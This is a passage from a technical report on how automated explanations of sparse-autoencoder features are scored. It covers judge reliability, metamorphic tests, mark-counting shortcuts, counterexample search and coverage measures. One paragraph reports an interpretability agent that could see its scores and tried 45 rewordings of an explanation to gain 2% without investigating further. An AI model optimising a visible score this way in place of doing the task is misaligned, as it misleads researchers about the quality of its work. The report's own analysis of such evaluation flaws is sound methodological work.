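$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two judges agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance.

*Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) measured agreement (kappa) on six categories of synchronised behaviour, such as singing in unison. Human coders averaged 0.573, while pairs drawn from seven language models averaged 0.233. The models did worse where people agreed less, and best on synchronous singing, where human kappa was 0.92. These categories are not feature explanations, and newer models may do better, but many explanations are at least as loose as "synchronous generic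 movement", one of the harder categories.

Interpretability papers report better figures, but these don't show that a judge is accurate enough for rare features. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two people rated the plausibility of interpretations for 40 features, with a weighted kappa of 0.841. But they rated each interpretation as a whole instead of judging text by text, and the sample deliberately mixed low, middle and high scorers, which makes agreement easier. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way of training sparse autoencoders, reports that its judge, GPT-5-mini, matched human answers on 97.3% of items, but the correlation with the human results was only 0.74. A high match rate is easy to get when most items are obvious. For a rare feature like the one in the earlier example, a judge who accepted 2.7% of the passages that don't fit would bring the measured precision below 4%.

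To compute purity, van der Ben and colleagues have the judge rate each text 0, 1 or 2 and drop the doubtful texts, which are those rated 1. This makes the remaining labels more dependable, but it also removes texts near the boundary of the explanation, where counterexamples are likely to be.

It seems better to keep the doubtful texts and calculate precision both with and without them. Suppose that 60 texts clearly fit an explanation and 54 of them activate the feature. Another 20 texts are doubtful, and 2 of them activate it. Precision is 54/60, or 0.90, if the explanation is read strictly and the doubtful texts are left out, and 56/80, or 0.70, if it is read generously and they are included. The gap comes from the explanation's wording, so testing more texts of the same kinds won't close it.

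### Metamorphic tests of the judge

Testers can also find some errors without knowing any right answers. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed deriving new tests from ones that a program has apparently passed. In one of their examples, a program finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. Checking that no shorter path exists is impractical, but the distance from $x$ to $y$ must equal the distance from $y$ to $x$. If the program returns two different distances, at least one is wrong.

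*Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) calls a property of this kind a metamorphic relation. The relation must hold for the problem being tested, so reversing the trip is not a valid test in a network with one-way links.

The method adapts well to judges, because it is often clear that two questions have the same answer even when the answer itself is debatable. Some possible relations are:

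| Change | What should happen to the judge's answer |
|---|---|
| Reword "names of months" as "what the twelve parts of the year are called" | It stays the same |
| Replace "June" with "August" in "14 June 1998" | It stays the same |
| Show the text first in a batch instead of last | It stays the same |
| Broaden "names of summer months" to "names of months" | A yes stays a yes |

Van der Ben and colleagues ran a version of the first of these tests, comparing scores rather than single answers. They had a model write three paraphrases of each explanation and scored all four versions on the same texts. Fuzzing scores changed a great deal, as the low figures given earlier show. Simulation, at 0.86 and 0.93 on the two models, was about as steady as detection, and purity reached 0.65 and 0.85. They conclude that a metric whose scores change when an explanation is paraphrased depends more on wording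 than on meaning. They acknowledge that their figures may make the steadier metrics look better than they are, because the same model, Gemini Flash, wrote the paraphrases and did the scoring.

A violation needs interpretation too, because a paraphrase may have changed the meaning slightly. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) treat a violation as a reason to investigate rather than proof of failure. They study a different kind of explanation, numerical scores for how much each input variable matters to a prediction, and compare all their results with those of random scores.

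Satisfying the four relations in the table is weak evidence that a judge is reliable, because a judge who rejects every text also satisfies them. Comparing versions of a test cannot reveal a flaw that every version shares. To find such a flaw, a researcher needs a baseline from outside the procedure, such as the score someone could get without the explanation.

### Counting marks instead of reading explanations

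*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) measured that baseline. The main data are 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 randomly chosen features of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small. In a typical run, a language model judged twenty activating texts and five non-activating ones. Chen compared these judges with rules that may use the positions of the tokens and marks, but not the explanation or the words of the text.

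The most successful rule that doesn't depend on where the marks fall relies on a detail of how the code places them. In an activating text, the code marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 of the highest in that text. A silent text has no active tokens, so the code marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number of active tokens in the run's activating texts, rounded up. That average counts every token with an activation above zero, including those too weak to be marked in an activating text. As a result, silent texts have more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9.

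The rule outputs "yes" if the number of marks differs from $n$, and "no" otherwise. Its balanced accuracy is 0.969, while the stored language-model judges average 0.838. In one run every silent text has two marks and every activating text has one, so the rule gets all 25 items right.

However, Chen supplies the rule with $n$, a number that the code calculates from the activations and that a judge never sees. Chen also tried a rule without $n$, which answers "yes" whenever a text has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in its run. This rule scored 0.905, but Chen had chosen it after looking at the data. In a preregistered test on 500 new features, it scored 0.902 and the judges scored 0.844. On a small set of runs from Gemma 2 2B, the advantage without $n$ was too uncertain to establish.

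| Items | Mark-counting rule | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, rule given $n$ | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2, 500 new features, rule not given $n$ | 0.902 | 0.844 |
| Gemma, 27 runs, rule given $n$ | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Gemma, 27 runs, rule not given $n$ | 0.837 | 0.794 |

Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. The reconstruction is convincing because, in all 2,030 runs checked, a version of the original scoring code gave the same marks on every item and reproduced the stored order of items.

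Simulation data can also contain shortcuts. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top-activating texts first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five texts and 0 for all others gives a mean correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the explanations. GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts, so it could not have used this shortcut.

The fuzzing judges also don't seem to have counted marks. If they had, they would have rejected activating texts with $n$ marks more often than other activating texts, and they did not. The rule shows that 0.838 is an unremarkable score on these items, but not whether the judges relied on the shortcut to reach it. Chen tested that by removing the shortcut.

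### Matched marks and shuffled explanations

The repair gives each silent text the marks of an activating text of the same length. A rule's balanced accuracy exceeds 0.5 only if it answers "yes" more often for activating texts than for silent ones. A rule that uses only the marks can't do this once the marks have the same distribution in both groups, so it scores 0.5. The counting rule fell from 0.969 to 0.499. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original judges, which Chen ran again for this comparison, scored 0.861 before the repair and changed by only 0.001, so its score came from something other than the marks.

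The judge could still be relying on a clue in the text instead of the explanation. For instance, activating texts for the months feature contain many digits, so a judge might pick them out as a group whatever the explanation said. Shuffling the explanations, so that the judge sees one that belongs to another feature, controls for this.

Chen compared real explanations with shuffled ones in a simulation experiment on 49 features, using passages cut at random positions so that the peak activation could fall anywhere. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, had a mean correlation of 0.331 when given the real explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 and 0.019. Both judges were clearly using the explanations, since their scores fell close to zero when the explanations were shuffled and always predicting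 the peak at the same position gave at most 0.015.

Published rankings may still be right, because a shortcut that raises every feature's score equally does not change their order. Chen compared Jev's scores for the same 49 features on Neuronpedia's stored excerpts and on the new passages, and found a rank correlation of 0.73. By a criterion fixed in advance, the test did not show that the shortcut had reordered the features. The matched marks also barely changed the gap between two autoencoders that Paulo and colleagues had compared, at least with Llama as the judge.

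This is limited reassurance, because it is unknown whether the test would detect a real reordering. When Chen planted a position cue in the data for half of the features, the test never reported harm in 200 attempts, but the cue hardly changed the ranking, so there may have been no harm to detect.

### When a score is evidence about an explanation

Chen turns these checks into a rule. Let $S(e)$ be the judge's score with the real explanation, $S(\tilde e)$ the score with a shuffled one, and $S_0$ the best score of any explanation-free rule on the same items, from a list fixed in advance. The score is evidence about the explanation only if

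$$S(e) > S_0 \quad\text{and}\quad S(\tilde e) \leq S_0.$$

Both conditions follow from the severity requirement that a false explanation should probably have scored lower. The first condition excludes cases where a rule that ignores the explanation scores at least $S(e)$, because even a bad explanation could then have scored that well. But no list of such rules is complete, so the judge may be using a clue that nobody thought to include. The second condition excludes this case, in which the score should stay high when an irrelevant explanation replaces the original.

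The stored fuzzing scores do not meet the first condition, because 0.838 is below 0.969. Jev's scores on the new passages meet both conditions when the fixed-position predictions are used as the list.

The first condition may be too strict. Suppose a judge scores 0.84 with the real explanation and 0.50 with a shuffled one, on items where counting marks would score 0.97. The drop of 0.34 is good evidence that the explanation carries information about the feature, even though a trivial rule does better. The 0.84 alone is not good evidence of this, so it would be sensible to report all three scores and not just the verdict.

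Both conditions are also easy to meet. The explanation "names of months" can score 0.999 on detection despite being too broad, and it would pass easily because a shuffled explanation such as "names of rivers" would score about 0.5 on the same texts. A shuffled explanation is an extreme mutant, an altered version so different from the original that almost any test suite rejects it.

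## Ways of finding counterexamples

A nearly correct explanation, such as "names of months" for a feature that fires on dates, is harder to reject than a shuffled one. To reject it, the test suite must include texts on which the explanation and the feature disagree, and there are few of them. Researchers can search for these texts or write them. The table lists the main methods, roughly in order of effort. It also classifies them by the kind of counterexample they find, which is this report's adaptation, since most of the papers use other terms.

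| Source of texts | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | Both kinds, seldom | Most rare errors |
| Activating text | Too-narrow counterexamples | Every too-broad one |
| Retrieved near misses | Mainly too-broad counterexamples | Cases that the corpus lacks or the search ranks low |
| Texts written to fit the explanation | Too-broad counterexamples | Every too-narrow one |
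| Texts modelled on activating ones | Both kinds | Cases unlike the examples |
| Injected words | One kind, depending on the explanation | Errors that a few words cannot trigger |
| Agents that test hypotheses in rounds | Both kinds | Errors that the agent never suspects |

### Random, activating and near-miss texts

In the invented set of 100,000 texts, "names of months" has 200 too-broad counterexamples, which mention a month outside a date, and 100 too-narrow ones, which mention a weekday without a month. A researcher needs about 1,500 random texts for a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the too-broad counterexamples, and about 3,000 for at least one of the too-narrow ones. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of texts would add about 30 false too-broad counterexamples to the about six real ones in a sample of 3,000.

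Too-narrow counterexamples take much less work to find, because the researcher can first measure the feature on a large corpus and then show the judge only the texts that activate it. In the invented set, a quarter of the activating texts have a weekday and no month, so ten activating texts chosen at random have a 94% chance of including at least one of these, while the ten strongest include none. Parkhamchuk and Payne report a similar difference in practice in a LessWrong forum post about features of Gemma 2 2B. The strongest activations often suggest a clean pattern, while the weaker ones, more than 98% of the total, look different and much noisier.

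Showing that an explanation is too broad takes silent texts, and the obvious place to look is among those that resemble activating ones. Ma and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on falsifying explanations, select negative sentences by similarity for this reason. They report that these close negatives refute explanations more effectively and expose biases in existing interpretability methods. (*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* picks its harder negatives differently, from texts on which a feature with a similar decoder fires.)

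The months feature shows how much the choice of negatives can matter. Suppose 50 of the 100 silent texts in a detection test mention a month outside a date. The judge says yes to all 50, and balanced accuracy drops from 0.87, the score with random silent texts, to about 0.63. The lower score exposes the error, but it does not estimate how often the explanation is wrong about ordinary text, because the researcher chose how many of these texts to include.

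Retrieval also depends on how similarity is measured. A search for texts similar to "14 June 1998" might return "14.06.1998" and a page of invoice numbers, neither of which names a month, and rank "June is the wettest month" far down the list. A search for texts similar to the explanation would probably find the sentence about June, if the corpus contains it.

### Texts written to fit the explanation

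If the corpus has too few near misses, a language model can write some. Huang and colleagues estimated precision this way in 2023, and *SAEExplainer* (2026) includes a recent version of the prompt. It gives a model the explanation and asks for sentences of 15 to 30 words that should activate the feature strongly. Each sentence must match the explanation unambiguously, and the set should be diverse and cover different aspects of the pattern. This method will not expose an explanation that is too narrow, because the model writes only sentences that fit the explanation. For example, "names of months" would not lead a model to write "Tuesday the 14th", even if the feature also activates on dates like that.

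Prompting a model to write examples from an explanation can also miss counterexamples that show the explanation is too broad, because the prompt asks for clear and natural examples. Given "names of months", the model may well write about birthdays and appointments, with a full date in each sentence. If the feature responds only to full dates, the explanation will still pass. A prompt meant to refute the explanation should ask for sentences that fit its wording but differ as much as possible from the texts it was based on.

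### Texts modelled on activating ones

When a feature does not activate on a text written to fit its explanation, the explanation may be wrong, or the feature may be unreliable and fail to activate on some texts for no reason anyone could describe. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) distinguish these two possibilities by testing the feature without using the explanation.

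Tian and colleagues collect 15 short excerpts that activate a feature: the ten that activate it most strongly and five from a sample weighted by activation strength. GPT-4.1-mini then writes ten similar texts, and the feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatic explanation to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues attribute this to explanations that are too general, which agrees with the 2025 finding about overly broad explanations.

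Their main experiment used a sparse autoencoder with about a million features. They sampled 10,000 and kept the 2,061 that fired often enough and still fired on shortened excerpts. Most of these had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 whose explanations scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. (Parkhamchuk and Payne cite the study as showing that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but 82 out of 1,347 is only 6%.)

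Ten texts per feature give a rough estimate. A feature that fires on 70% of such texts would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 probably scored low by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 23, because the same feature would score 0.2 or less only about once in 600 attempts.

The silent texts also seem to have been fair tests. Human raters, who did not know where each text came from, compared 62 silent texts with the feature's real examples and called 79% indistinguishable. Tian and colleagues mixed in 24 real activating texts as a positive control, and the raters called 83% of those indistinguishable. The raters judged all 16 texts written for other features to be unrelated or weakly related.

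If people can't tell the silent texts from the activating ones, no short description of the feature would separate them either. The explanation still fails, but rewriting it is unlikely to help. Such features may be more common in larger autoencoders, because average sensitivity fell with width in all seven types that Tian and colleagues compared.

The method can also be used to test an explanation, although it was not designed for that. For the months feature, a model whose examples include dates with weekdays may write "Monday the 3rd", a counterexample showing that "names of months" is too narrow. But the model imitates its examples, so it will keep writing dates and is unlikely to produce "June is the wettest month".

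### Injected words and "reasoning" features

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) test the claim that certain features track reasoning. Several research groups had made this claim because the features fire more on step-by-step solutions than on other text. But such solutions also contain many words like "wait" and "therefore", and a feature that detects only those words would show the same difference.

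An idealised calculation in the paper shows why an autoencoder might favour such words. It writes the model's internal state on a reasoning text as

$$h = a v_1 + b g.$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait", and $g$ is a random vector spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, representing whatever varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. If the autoencoder's directions match these exactly, a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$, or to zero if it is smaller than that. With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and $k - 1 = 100$, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The other coordinates have a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1} = 0.1$, and about 95% of them become zero. Real training is more complicated, so this example makes cue detectors plausible but doesn't show that any particular feature is one.

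The experiments cover 22 configurations, which differ mainly in the model, the layer and the reasoning dataset. In each, Ma and colleagues picked up to 100 candidate features that best separated reasoning texts from general text. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into 64-token passages of general text, usually three single words, and measured the change as

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{injected}} - \bar{a}_{\text{baseline}}}{s},$$

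where $\bar{a}$ is the mean activation and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. They tried eight ways of inserting the words and counted the most effective one.

In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates fired more strongly after the injection, counting shifts of $d = 0.2$ or more. Including the additional experiments widens this range to between 43% and 96%. Large shifts, with $d$ of at least 0.8, occurred in 23% to 66% of the candidates in the main configurations.

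A shift in the average is weaker evidence than a set of counterexamples, because it doesn't show how many passages crossed a threshold. In one configuration, injection raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning texts, but the median rose only from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on reasoning texts.

A passage that activates the feature but contains no reasoning is a too-narrow counterexample to the explanation "reasoning". Injection can find only this kind of counterexample here, because adding three stray words to a web page does not turn it into reasoning. When an explanation is about words, injection can find too-broad counterexamples. For example, adding "June" to a sentence about guitars makes it fit the explanation "names of months", so the sentence is a counterexample if the feature does not activate.

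### Ten rounds of counterexamples

Some candidates barely reacted to injected words. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these from each configuration and had Gemini 3 Pro try to refute them. The model saw the words and passages that activated the feature most, guessed what pattern it detects, and wrote five texts of each kind per round. The paper treats the presence of reasoning as the truth and the feature as the prediction, so its terms translate as follows:

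| Term in the paper | Text | Feature's activation | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | Contains no reasoning | Above half of its maximum on the reasoning texts | Too-narrow counterexample |
| False negative | Reasoning in different words | Below 5% of that maximum | Too-broad counterexample |

The search ended after ten rounds, or as soon as it had found three valid counterexamples of each kind. This stopping rule limits what can be inferred about error rates from the counts. None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations passed. Gemini classified all of them as detectors of something other than reasoning, 236 with high confidence. None of the 126 features tested in the additional experiments passed either.

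One feature activates on the phrase "First, I need to". It activated as strongly when the phrase began a sentence about wiping a table as it did in a maths solution. The feature did not activate on a solution about sharing nine cookies among three friends after Gemini rewrote it to omit the phrase.

Ma and colleagues do not report a positive control, which would be a feature that fits its explanation and passes the same procedure. Without one, a result of zero out of 248 could mean that no candidate tracks reasoning, or that the procedure rejects every feature.

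The second possibility is a concern because ten rounds allow 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample. Even if each attempt had only a 10% chance of success, the search would find at least three of a given kind about 89% of the time. An explanation could therefore easily fail despite holding for nine in ten of these adversarial texts.

The paper also describes no independent check that the texts fit their intended categories. One "non-reasoning" text describes someone working out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom by looking for the pre-drilled holes. This is practical reasoning, so a real reasoning feature should fire on it. Conversely, one supposed paraphrase of a reasoning passage only states that context helps AI systems understand ambiguous queries. It contains no visible reasoning, so a reasoning feature should not fire on it.

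However, most of the searches were short. In a breakdown of 153 features, three quarters took one or two rounds, and only three features took all ten. Two rounds contain ten attempts at each kind of counterexample, so for most features at least three in ten attempts succeeded. This suggests that Gemini was finding common errors rather than rare exceptions. Overall, the study gives good evidence that many supposed reasoning features detect turns of phrase, but weaker evidence that none of them tracks reasoning.

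A control would be fairly easy to add. Nobody has a proven reasoning feature to test, but a researcher could build an artificial one by replacing the feature's activation with a judge's rating of how much reasoning a text contains. The explanation "reasoning" would then be correct by construction, at least as far as the judge can tell. If Gemini could still find three counterexamples of each kind, the procedure or the judge would be flawed. A simple months detector with the explanation "names of months" would be another useful control.

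### Agents as testers

Gemini's task in that study was to refute one fixed explanation. An interpretability agent can instead propose an explanation, write texts to test it, measure the activations, revise the explanation and repeat. It can look for both kinds of counterexample and use each failure to decide where to look next.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces an agent that writes 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 matched texts that should not. The agent ranks competing explanations on seven measures and revises them up to four times. In one case, the original explanation was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that texts also had to be in informal French to activate the feature.

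A revised explanation beat the original for 64% of features when the agent used GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, though the Claude test had only 60 features. These figures are weaker evidence of improvement than they seem, because each original was ranked against up to four revisions. If all five explanations were equally good and the ranking were random, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The French example is better evidence that testing helped, because it shows what the original got wrong.

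Parkhamchuk and Payne found no gain from using an agent. They first examined 50 explanations from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for the standard method, and judged that 19 had serious faults. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and another seven described the feature's inputs when the feature was about the model's next word. The other five were wrong or hard to read.

They then gave an agent tools for avoiding these faults. The agent could write texts that should activate the feature, texts that should not, pairs that differ in a single element, and adversarial texts meant to disprove its current explanation. For one feature that seemed to be about video, the agent wrote sentences about music videos, and the results showed that the feature responds to recorded evidence instead.

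Parkhamchuk and Payne compared the agent with Delphi and with human interpretability researchers on 27 features. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, wrote the automatic explanations and scored all of them. The embedding score in the table compares numerical representations of the explanation and the texts.

| Source of the explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
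| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

(The post's own summary sets the experts' 58% for detection against the averages of the other two, which makes the gap look larger than it is.)

The scoring method is a more likely cause of the experts' low scores than the messiness of the features. Parkhamchuk and Payne take the table as weak evidence of a ceiling, because they think many features are too messy for any short explanation to score well. But a ceiling would not explain why the experts scored so far below the other two. For one feature, an expert wrote that it activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This explanation scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's shorter "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne also think the careful qualifications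 confuse the judge.

Narrowing "video" to "recorded evidence" also does little to raise an agent's standard detection score, because few random silent texts mention video. The agent could see its scores as it worked, and it learned to optimize them. On one feature it ran five rounds of tests, then tried 45 rewordings of the explanation to gain 2%, without investigating further. The comparison therefore can't show whether agents write better explanations. A fairer comparison would score all three on near misses that none of them had seen.

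*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse task with much stronger models. An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text, and must find the best match among 131,072 features. It writes contrasting texts, for instance some in Portuguese and some in English about Portuguese, and measures which features distinguish them. The benchmark has 20 such tasks and compares the features chosen by ten agents with those chosen by experts.

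Kimi K3 had the highest overall score of any agent, 65.8, against 85.6 for the experts' features. Most of this gap has little to do with finding counterexamples. On selectivity, which measures how well the chosen feature separates texts about the concept from misleading and unrelated ones, Kimi K3 scored 92.9 and the experts 98.9. The agents did much worse at picking features that change what the model writes when a researcher amplifies them. The best agent scored 31.5 on this measure, and the experts scored 57.8.

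Tan and colleagues also found that agents could design contrasts that ruled out false candidates but often misread the measurements. This is a good reason to let an agent write the texts for testing an explanation but have a short program decide whether the explanation passes, using a fixed threshold and pass rule.

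## Coverage of the cases an explanation speaks about

Agents and people can test only for errors they suspect. One precaution is to list the cases a test suite should include before writing any tests, and then check the suite against the list. Coverage is the share of the listed cases that the suite includes.

### Statement and branch coverage

In software, the list usually comes from the program itself. This function is meant to return the number of days in February:

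```
def days_in_february(year):
    days = 28
    if year % 4 == 0:
        days = 29
    return days
```

Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable statements that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests produce, where each "if" has two outcomes. Testing the function on 2023 runs three of its four statements. Testing it on 2024 runs all four, which gives 100% statement coverage but only 50% branch coverage, because the condition is never false. Testing both years gives 100% on both measures.

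The function returns the right answer for both years but the wrong one for 1900, which was not a leap year, because the programmer forgot the rule about century years. The code has no statements for the missing rule, so no coverage measure derived from the code can reveal the omission. A tester who started from the specification, here the rules of the calendar, would have listed century years as a case.

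The list of cases for an explanation can likewise come from its wording or from the texts that activate the feature. The terms "wording coverage" and "activation coverage" are not established, and both measures are adaptations.

### Cases from the wording

The explanation "names of months" refers to 12 months. A month's name can appear in a date, in ordinary prose, as a person's name, or as another word, as in "they march at dawn". If the texts are in English, French and Spanish, there are 12 × 4 × 3 = 144 combinations of month, use and language. Wording coverage is the share of these combinations that appear in at least one text in the suite.

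Pairwise testing needs fewer tests, because it requires only that every two values from different lists occur together in at least one test. There are 48 pairs of a month and a use, and each text contains one of them, so the suite needs at least 48 texts. The table shows that 48 are enough. E, F and S stand for the language of each text.

| Use | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
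|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a date | S | E | F | S | E | F | S | E | F | S | E | F |
| In prose | E | F | S | E | F | S | E | F | S | E | F | S |
| Person's name | F | S | E | F | S | E | F | S | E | F | S | E |
| Another word | S | E | F | S | E | F | S | E | F | S | E | F |

Every row and every column contains all three languages, so each language occurs with each month and each use. Pairwise testing catches errors that depend on one or two of the values, but it can miss errors that depend on all three. For example, the only one of these 48 texts that uses May in a date is in English. If the feature fired on every date except French ones in May, the 48 texts would not reveal the error, but the full list of 144 would.

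*ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026), a software package for measuring test coverage of neural networks, includes a related measure that does not need handwritten lists. This measure, input distribution coverage, trains a second network to compress each input into a small set of numbers, then checks how many combinations of their values the tests include. It does not depend on a tester's imagination, but the numbers may have no known meaning, so a gap in coverage may be hard to interpret.

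Some combinations cannot exist, like code that no input can reach. In the bottom row of the table, only four of the twelve texts seem possible. French "Mars" is also a planet, English "may" and "august" are ordinary words, and Spanish "julio" is also the joule, a unit of energy. "October" has no everyday second meaning in any of the three languages. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, consider full coverage impractical even for ordinary software, partly because of such impossible goals. Removing the other eight texts leaves 40 and loses no other pair, because each month already appears in the same language in a date. But each removal should have a stated reason, since a researcher could otherwise raise coverage by deleting the cases that were hard to find.

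The prose row contains twelve counterexamples to the explanation "names of months", which is too broad because the feature does not activate on months outside dates. The tester found them by listing the uses of month names. A tester who listed only months and languages could fill all 36 combinations with full dates and report 100% coverage without finding a counterexample.

### Cases from the activating texts

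None of the 144 combinations covers "Tuesday the 14th", because they all require a month's name or a word spelled like one, and the explanation doesn't mention weekdays. Complete wording coverage therefore cannot reveal that the feature responds to weekdays in dates, just as complete code coverage cannot reveal the missing rule about century years.

Activation coverage can reveal it. A natural way to divide the activating texts is by how strongly they activate the feature. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, describe a measure of this type, k-multisection neuron coverage. It finds the range of a neuron's output on the training data, splits the range into $k$ bands $B_1, \dots, B_k$, and counts the bands that the tests reach. For a single feature with activation strength $s(x)$, the coverage of a suite $T$ is

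$$\frac{|\{\,j : s(x) \in B_j \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}|}{k}.$$

The detection test of Paulo and colleagues already fills ten such bands, although they don't use the term.

Bands are most useful for rare cases. Ten random activating texts would probably include a date with only a weekday anyway. Suppose the feature also fired weakly on "Easter 1998" and similar phrases, which made up only 2% of its activating texts but were the only texts in the lowest band. Ten random activating texts would include one of these only 18% of the time, while a suite with one text from every band always would. If dates with months also fell into the lowest band, this would no longer be guaranteed, because the suite could include one of those instead.

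It is also useful to divide cases by their position in the text. A feature might fire on dates at the top of a letter but not in the middle of a paragraph, in which case the explanation "dates" would be too broad. The texts that activate the feature would not prove this on their own, but if none of them had a date in the middle of a paragraph, dates in that position would be worth testing next.

Activation coverage cannot show directly that an explanation is too broad. Adding a band for texts that don't activate the feature hardly helps, because 99.6% of the texts in the invented set would belong to that band, and testing any one of them would count as covering it. A researcher therefore needs both a list of activation bands and a list of the cases the explanation speaks about.

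### One neuron in four collections of text

The source of a text also matters, because the meaning people read into a neuron can change with the collection they search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this with BERT, a 2018 language model. They ran four collections of text through the model and looked at the ten sentences from each that most strongly activated a neuron.

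In questions from Quora, neuron 221 of the last layer seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. In sentences from a Wikipedia-based question-answering set, it seemed to respond to historical events, or to sentences that begin with a date. In novels, the sentences that activated it most described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets. Anyone who searched only one collection would have found a clear pattern and written a wrong explanation.

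To check that these patterns were not imagined, two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. However, both also found a pattern in 27 of the 33 sets from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. A clear pattern in the top texts is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a meaning of its own. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

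Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal states. A simple classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from using those states, so each collection occupies its own region. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together. The ten sentences furthest in almost any direction therefore tend to resemble each other, and they differ from one collection to the next.

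These results concern whole-sentence summaries in an old model, and features of a sparse autoencoder may be less affected. But the same thing could easily happen to the months feature. Most dates in news reports include a month, while many in notes from weekly meetings would look like "Tuesday the 14th". Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several collections, which amounts to coverage by source.

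*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) reports a figure of this type. It counts how many parts of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, supply the top texts for each neuron it studies, and finds at least two in every case. It argues that this variety makes a consistent pattern more meaningful. But two sources is a low threshold, and the paper leaves weaker activations to future work, so a feature like the invented one could meet the threshold while its response to weekdays went unnoticed.

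### Coverage and fault detection in software

Software researchers have argued for decades about whether high coverage makes a test suite better at finding errors. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, carried out what was then the largest study. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developer-written tests of five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. For each suite they measured three types of coverage, one of them close to what American regulators require for the most critical aircraft software, and counted how many small planted faults the suite detected.

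Inozemtseva and Holmes found a high rank correlation, from 0.79 to 0.95, between a test suite's coverage and the share of faults it detected when they ignored suite size. But larger suites have higher coverage and also find more faults. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was usually low to moderate, though it varied a lot between programs, falling to almost zero for one and staying between 0.46 and 0.85 for another. Stricter types of coverage were no more informative than statement coverage. They conclude that low coverage can point to untested parts of a program, but that high coverage does not indicate an effective suite.

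*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), which appeared at the same conference, reached a more favourable conclusion about coverage. It compared suites across many projects instead of many suites for one project, on the grounds that developers usually have one suite to evaluate. It found that statement coverage best predicted how many planted faults a suite would detect.

Researchers from both papers later worked together on the disagreement. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that it is a mistake to hold size fixed. Coverage and size rise together, so fixing size leaves less variation in coverage and necessarily weakens coverage's correlation with fault detection. The paper also argues that correlations have a ceiling when the outcome is whether a suite finds one particular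 fault. In one of its examples, 91% of random suites containing a tenth of the available tests find the fault, so even a perfect relationship could produce a correlation of only 0.56. The first objection applies to Inozemtseva and Holmes. The second doesn't apply directly, because they measured the share of many faults that each suite found.

For 231 real faults, Chen and colleagues built test suites as a tester might, picking tests at random and keeping each one only if it increased coverage. These suites were more likely to find the fault than random suites of the same size. So coverage helps with choosing tests, even if high coverage is poor evidence that the finished suite is good.

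The months example has the same structure. Four random texts from the invented set have less than a 1% chance of including a month outside a date. If the researcher draws the four only from texts that mention a month, the chance rises to 87%. If she takes one text for each of the four uses, she is certain to include a month outside a date. Most of the gain comes from sampling only texts that fit the explanation, and the rest comes from covering each use.

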